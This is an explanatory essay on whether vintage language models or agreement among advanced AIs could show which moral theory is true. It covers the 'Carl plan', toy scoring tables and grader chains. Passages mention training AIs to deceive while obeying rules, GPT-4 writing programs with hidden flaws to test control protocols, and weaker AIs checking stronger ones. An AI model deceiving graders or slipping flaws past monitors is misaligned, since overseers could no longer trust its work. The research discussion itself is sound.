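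TypewriterLM's failure to recall an event is weak evidence that the event was absent from its training text. The model gave fully correct answers about only 0.1 percent of events after its cutoff, but it also did so for only 6.2 percent of earlier events that were probably in that text. Modern values are harder to detect than modern facts, as the researchers warn, because values have no date to check. Researchers could estimate the danger by training another copy with a small, known amount of modern text added. If one part in a thousand noticeably changed the model's moral verdicts, they would need to get leakage well below that level.

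Instruction training can also introduce modern values, because developers often teach a model to answer questions using examples or ratings from current models. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by building every answer from the words of a pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But Claude wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples, and modern models helped decide which examples to keep. Those models might select answers that fit modern values, even when every word in the answers is old. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a base model and measuring the probabilities it assigns to different verdicts.

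### Dissenters in the archive

Old text also includes the views of people who were ahead of their time. A model trained on text up to 1850 could condemn slavery because its training data included abolitionist writing. Deleting that writing wouldn't be enough, because the abolitionists' opponents discussed their arguments. According to Crooked Timber's *Anti-presentism = anti-wokeism ?* (2023), early defences of slavery, such as that of the theologian Jonathan Edwards, were written only because other people condemned it. A defence that answers an objection usually has to state it. If researchers deleted the defences too, the model would have little text left on the morality of slavery.

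The same post points out that enslaved people's thoughts are almost completely missing from the record, although they expressed them by revolting whenever they could. So an archive can leave out a moral view that millions of people held. If a restricted model reached such a view, it would have rediscovered something missing from the archive, and researchers should not describe the view as new.

Researchers may not be able to remove all the dissent from the training text, but they could train models with different proportions removed and compare them. If the models' response to argument weakened steadily as more dissent was removed, imitation would be a likely explanation. If the response stayed about the same until almost no dissent was left, reasoning would be more plausible.

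A cutoff date doesn't give a model a single historical point of view. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) makes this point about Talkie, whose training text ends in 1930 but includes earlier writing. Some of its verdicts may be Victorian and others typical of the 1920s. If Talkie changes its verdict, it could therefore be switching from one decade's view to another's. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether the new verdict was already common somewhere in the training text.

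### Asking a modern model to imagine the past

Telling a powerful modern model to answer as someone from 1880 would be much cheaper than training one on restricted text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tested a version of this by having GPT-4o continue passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914. Even with these period examples, its output did not consistently match the style of the time.

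Newer models do better. Underwood and colleagues wrote 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. On the questions that ask for a new passage suited to a particular author, genre or setting, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, while genuine period text scores about 90. But modern models still exaggerate whatever differs most from current norms, and can, for example, make the women in their stories implausibly pious.

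Talkie's chat version scored only 32.9 on the same writing questions. The researchers also checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to the genuine historical answer than to false or anachronistic ones. On the writing questions, Talkie's base model did so 24.9 percent of the time, compared with 13.6 percent for its modern twin. This suggests that restricting the training text makes a difference, and that researchers will learn more from Talkie's probabilities than from its conversation.

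The modern model's exaggeration is a serious problem for a moral experiment. If it played a Victorian and gave up a prejudice after hearing an argument, it might only have stopped playing the part. Telling it to ignore everything after 1880 doesn't reliably help, especially when later knowledge is only indirectly relevant, as modern views about equality are to a question about a schoolteacher's job.

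## Would agreement among advanced AIs show which moral theory is true?

Restricting a model's training text is one way to keep human answers out of it. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested a different safeguard in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. He would test how well an AI reasons on questions with known answers before asking it about ethics. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog calls this the "Carl plan" in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research organization Forethought.

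### Choosing the rules first

Developers already train models with a constitution to make them less harmful. Shulman would use the same method to teach models rules for forming beliefs. The rules might include asking whether you would judge an argument the same way if it helped the other political side, and stating a hypothesis before looking at the data. Researchers would score different sets of rules on questions with known answers and keep the most accurate set. Shulman wants the set to be small and simple, because a huge one could contain a ready-made answer to every question. Researchers would also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until the deception failed. Then they would apply the rules to harder subjects, including ethics.

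Shulman's best evidence that such rules matter comes from science. Perhaps only about half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate, but when journals accept studies before anyone knows the results, the findings replicate about as often as you would expect from their statistics.

Bentham's Bulldog imagines several superintelligent AIs, each with its own "epistemic constitution", a set of principles about how to reason. The AIs might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, or in how much accuracy they would sacrifice for a simpler theory. The argument for trusting the most successful one can be put like this:

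1. Some rules for forming beliefs produce more correct answers than others on questions we can check.
2. The rules that do best on those questions are probably also the best rules for ethics.
3. An advanced AI could apply them to ethics skilfully and honestly.
4. Skilful and honest use of the best rules leads to true moral beliefs, or at least closer to them than people have come.
5. So we should trust that AI's answers about ethics more than our own.

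Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. This figure is a personal judgment.

### Three AIs, three theories

Suppose that three AIs choose between moral theories by calculating

score = w × fit + (1 − w) × simplicity.

Fit is the share of moral intuitions that a theory matches, simplicity runs from 0 to 1, and w is the weight an AI gives to fit. All the numbers here are invented.

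| Theory | Fit | Simplicity | AI A (w = 0.9) | AI B (w = 0.6) | AI C (w = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.760 | **0.880** |
| Utilitarianism plus a ban on using people as means | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.835 | **0.790** | 0.745 |
| A long list of duties and exceptions | 0.95 | 0.20 | **0.875** | 0.650 | 0.425 |

Each AI prefers a different theory, although they have the same evidence and none has made a mistake. AI C would push the man off the footbridge, and AI B would not.

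Researchers now give all three AIs 1,000 questions from physics, mathematics and forecasting. In physics, for example, w determines how closely a theory has to fit the observations. Suppose AI A gets 71 percent right, AI B 84 percent and AI C 77 percent. With so many questions, luck is very unlikely to explain AI B's 7-point lead over AI C, so the researchers adopt AI B's theory, which bans using people as means.

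Setting the scores equal gives the values of w at which the winning theory changes. Act utilitarianism wins when w is below 0.55, the ban wins between 0.55 and 0.83, and the list of duties wins above 0.83. If the best weight is 0.6 for the test questions but 0.5 for ethics, the researchers will choose the ban when they should choose act utilitarianism, even though their test found the right weight for the test questions.

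### Do methods carry over to ethics?

We have good reason to expect different weights. Simplicity guards against overfitting, so the more errors there are in the data, the more a scientist should favour it. Physicists can estimate the error in a measurement by repeating it or using a better instrument, but nobody can calculate what share of our moral intuitions is mistaken without already knowing a lot about what is right. So even if the same rule about errors holds in science and ethics, an AI would have to guess the error rate in ethics.

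Simplicity may not be evidence in philosophy at all. *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* (Huemer 2009) examines four explanations of why scientists should prefer simpler theories. None of them extends naturally to two philosophical views that people defend on grounds of simplicity, that everything is physical and that abstract objects such as numbers don't exist. According to Lange, the philosopher Elliott Sober concluded more cautiously that many such arguments in philosophy fall short of the good ones in science. Other philosophers dispute Huemer's conclusion, and his examples concern how many kinds of thing exist, whereas a moral theory is simple when it has few principles. But if simplicity turned out not to be evidence in ethics either, w should be 1, and the list of duties would win.

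Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning in philosophy may differ from good reasoning in other fields, but replies that the Carl plan gets us about as close to the right answers as possible. If AIs with excellent records in other fields can't do philosophy well, it is hard to see what could assure us that any AI can.

A reader replied in the comments on Forethought's newsletter that we can do more than extrapolate from a track record. If we know of a difference between physics and ethics, we can reason about it and adjust. Bentham's Bulldog then proposed also testing the AIs on philosophical questions where we are confident of the answer. The reader thought this was an improvement but still wanted to ask whether the AIs' rules are plausible in themselves. The test also depends on having a method for deciding which philosophical answers are right.

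An answer key made from human intuitions would bring back the circularity. Judging whether a rule is plausible in itself is better, but that is ordinary philosophy, so people would have to do some of the work they hoped to leave to the AIs. The computer engineer Wei Dai discussed with Forethought the broader question of whether we need to understand how philosophy works before we can trust AIs to do it.

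Shulman suggests testing AIs on questions that resemble philosophy more closely than ordinary physics does. One such test is whether an AI with only the data available in 1900 could predict quantum mechanics. The AI would have to reason without decisive evidence, as philosophers do, but we could check its answer. Owain Evans proposed similar tests for vintage models. But history contains few independent questions of this size. Shulman points out that an AI trained to give the right answers about quantum mechanics has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible.

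Physicists eventually found out whether quantum mechanics worked. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, argues that ethics never provides this kind of feedback.

Another reader of the Forethought essay denied that ethics is so different. Nobody can check that stars continue to exist after they pass out of the observable universe, but we believe it because we have a well-tested theory of physics. The reader thinks evidence about the world supports moral beliefs in a similar way.

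The Carl plan works for the factual part of a moral dispute. Shulman recalls the argument that women should not be allowed into a profession because they don't want to enter it. If they didn't want to enter it, the ban would be pointless, so a better reasoner would reject the argument whatever its moral views. But two people can agree on every fact about the footbridge and still disagree about pushing the man. The plan is therefore most promising for disputes that depend on false factual claims or bad logic, and much less promising for choosing between the theories in the table.

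### Good reasoning from bad premises

Reasoning may make an AI's beliefs coherent without making them true, as can happen in reflective equilibrium. Bentham's Bulldog admits that getting ethics right may require starting with the right intuitions, but gives two reasons for hope.

One argument is that evolution selected people for intelligence because it helped them reproduce, not for philosophical ability, and they came to know some philosophy anyway. An AI that is good at reasoning in general might do the same, especially if its developers also aim for philosophical skill. This argument assumes that people do have philosophical knowledge. Bentham's Bulldog gives the falsity of average utilitarianism as one example, but someone who thinks that moral views only reflect upbringing and biology won't count that as knowledge. The argument is more persuasive for subjects such as logic, where false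 beliefs often lead to visible mistakes.

The other reason is that AIs may lack common human biases. People care too little about the difference between a thousand victims and a million because they can't picture either number, and an AI might not have this problem. Most people would welcome this correction, but utilitarians and their opponents would still disagree about whether favouring one's family is a bias.

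Bentham's Bulldog also expects AIs to pick up many human intuitions from their training data. This would help an AI that has never felt pain judge that pain is bad, but it would also pass on mistakes that most people share.

### AIs that grade their successors

Bentham's Bulldog also describes an "escalating ladder" that doesn't depend on checkable questions. Philosophers would grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether the philosophers agree with their conclusions. Developers would use the grades to train better AIs, which would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan works only if people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Many philosophers can see that Derek Parfit's work is excellent, for instance, though they couldn't have written it.

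A reader replied that this assumption is "not at all obvious". Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ability to recognize good work may fail at some level, but would be surprised if a pattern that holds in other fields suddenly stopped. In many of those fields, however, judges can check the work independently. A mediocre mathematician can verify a brilliant proof line by line, and a bad cook can taste a good meal. A philosopher reading an argument far above their own level has much less to check it against.

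Small failures could also add up. Suppose that 95 percent of the time, graders choose the AI with better judgment over one that only sounds better. The chance that they choose correctly every time is about 60 percent over ten rounds (0.95¹⁰) and about 36 percent over twenty. Later graders might correct a bad choice, but graders that admire empty eloquence will probably select successors that admire it too.

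There is already some evidence of this danger. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model on its own judgments of which arguments were better, the model became more decisive but showed no sign of better moral judgment. Carlsmith describes a harder case, in which an AI can predict that people will give opposite answers depending on how it presents a question. Their approval is then weak evidence for either answer.

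Shulman's deception tests are a partial defence. He mentions an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 write programs with hidden flaws, then tested ways to get correct programs without letting any flawed ones through. Researchers can check whether a program is flawed, but they have no answer key to show whether the defence worked when an AI argues cleverly for a false moral theory. They could still plant logical mistakes in philosophical papers by stronger AIs and measure how often weaker AIs catch them. A sharp fall in that rate would show where weaker AIs stop being reliable checks on stronger ones, at least for mistakes in logic.

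Even perfect graders might not make the AIs agree, because the ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. Bentham's Bulldog replies that anyone who understands enough biology can see that evolution is true, and that enough philosophical skill would presumably reveal the truth of some moral theories in the same way. But biologists came to accept evolution partly because of fossils and experiments, and it is unclear what the equivalent evidence would be in ethics.

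### Agreement as evidence of moral facts

Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of AIs and trusting them where they agree. Hasan, in *Awesome Evidence for Morality*, goes further and treats such agreement as possible evidence for moral realism, here the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Hasan first imagines a galaxy whose stars spell out that Kant is right about everything. Nobody expects to find such a galaxy, but people might one day build AIs that reason very differently from one another and find that they agree about ethics. This agreement would be evidence for moral facts if it is more likely when such facts exist than when they don't.

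Agreement among AIs is weaker evidence for moral realism if they were likely to agree anyway. Suppose someone is 50 percent confident in moral realism. If the AIs would agree with probability 0.6 if realism is true and 0.2 if it is false, their agreement should raise that confidence to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75 percent. But if similar training makes those probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, agreement should raise it only to 53 percent. Disagreement should lower it to 33 percent in both cases.

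Hasan accepts that shared training data could explain the agreement, just as it may explain many of the correlated errors in current models. Another possible explanation is that cooperation is useful to almost any intelligent being, whatever its goals. Hasan replies that the agreement might not be just shared bias, so it should still count as some evidence. That is correct, but it could count for very little. Developers can also train AIs to hold nearly any moral view, so they would have to show that they hadn't trained the AIs to agree.

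The Carl plan makes it harder to infer from agreement which moral theory is true. If researchers keep only the AIs whose rules did best on the same questions, those AIs will probably reason alike. In the example above, every AI with a w between 0.55 and 0.83 would choose the ban on using people as means. A hundred such AIs would agree because researchers had selected them for similar weights. Agreement between AI A and AI C would be stronger evidence.

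Hasan also thinks it would be some evidence for realism if the AIs all rejected utilitarianism, even without agreeing on a replacement. But people who think there are no moral facts also reject utilitarianism, along with every other moral theory. Agreement that a theory is false is evidence for realism only if the AIs' reasons assume that some other moral claim is true.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, distinguishes an AI's own ethics from the ethics its designers gave it. To have its own, an AI would have to derive moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu argues that current language models can't derive their own principles. If so, agreement among them reflects what people taught them. Lu contrasts Deep Blue, which won at chess by applying human-designed rules at enormous speed, with AlphaGo, which found Go moves that professionals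 then studied and adopted. The equivalent of those moves in ethics might be a new argument that convinced philosophers with opposing views. They could assess it directly, without relying on how many AIs accepted it.

### What agreement would mean on different views of morality

If moral facts are independent of minds, AIs that reason well from very different starting points might converge on them. If they disagreed, at least one of them would be wrong. Disagreement would remove a reason for believing in moral realism but wouldn't refute it, since there could be moral facts that no reasoner can discover. Even if the AIs agreed, people might find the conclusion hard to accept because they couldn't easily tell whether the AIs had discovered the correct moral view or malfunctioned. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that, given realism, the correct view would probably strike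 most people as very strange.

Moral facts might instead depend on attitudes. On a simple form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another for you if you prefer it. On a more sophisticated form, it is better if you would prefer it after an ideal process of reflection. An AI with alien values could then reach a different moral view from yours without being mistaken, and agreement among a thousand such AIs would give you no reason to adopt their view. Agreement would be much more useful if each AI had tried to work out what you would think after reflection. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AIs would find this easier than discovering independent moral facts, because we can check what people would care about in other circumstances. We can only partly check this, however, since researchers could find out what you think after a month of reflection but not after a million years.

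On these views there may be no correct value of w. *Convergence and Compromise* lists the balance between intuitions and simplicity among the "free parameters" of subjective reflection, which each person has to settle in their own way. AI B's success in physics would then give you no reason to use its weight for your own values. The essay also warns against expecting people to agree after reflection because they mostly agree today. Two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot would still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. Two people who both became utilitarians could still disagree about which experiences are best.

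Finally, there may be no moral facts of either kind. According to error theory, moral claims are attempts to describe such facts and are all false, so agreement among AIs would be a shared mistake. According to non-cognitivism, moral claims express attitudes rather than describe facts, so agreement would be a shared attitude. In both cases, something other than moral facts would have to explain the agreement, such as similar training or the usefulness of cooperation.

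The AIs could also agree that moral realism is false. One reader of the Forethought essay predicted that a superintelligence would conclude this and that philosophers would refuse to believe it. The Carl plan gives as much reason to trust that conclusion as to trust a moral theory, since both are philosophical answers that nobody can check directly. A realist who would accept a moral theory from the AIs but reject this conclusion isn't really following the plan.

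*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes a compromise in case there are no moral facts. AIs would act on the decisions of an imaginary parliament, in which each moral view gets seats in proportion to the share of humanity that would hold it after ideal reflection. If half of humanity would come to rank populations by total welfare, for example, that view would get half the seats. This may be a fair way to handle disagreement, but a theory's share of the seats would show how many people would accept it, not whether it is true.

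### Learning to reflect as people do

Carlsmith thinks at least part of the philosophy we want from AIs may depend on human psychology. People extend concepts such as honesty to new cases in ways they endorse but can't fully describe. Other intelligent beings might extend them differently without being mistaken. Carlsmith imagines an AI with a concept of "schmonesty", which matches honesty in familiar cases but differs from it in unusual ones. If so, teaching an AI philosophy might be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it science.

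Carlsmith leaves open whether there is also an objectively correct way to do philosophy. He suggests that much of philosophy may just be clear reasoning plus habits that have worked in other fields, such as a preference for simplicity. To the extent that this is true, Shulman's tests would help. But where our way of doing philosophy is contingent, a high score in physics is no evidence that an AI extends moral concepts as we would.

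Carlsmith doubts that the AI's ability will be the main obstacle. A superintelligent AI could presumably predict how people would extend their idea of manipulation to a situation too complicated for them to understand, but making it reason that way itself is harder. People also reflect differently, so developers would have to decide whose way of reflecting to teach. Two AIs that had each learned faithfully from a different person might never agree.

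Experiments could show how much these differences matter. Carlsmith recommends letting AIs reflect on their ethical views under safe conditions and studying the views they reach. Researchers could vary the starting intuitions and the method of reflection separately. If the final views depended heavily on the method, as they did in the example with three AIs, researchers would have to justify their choice of method before treating any agreement as evidence.
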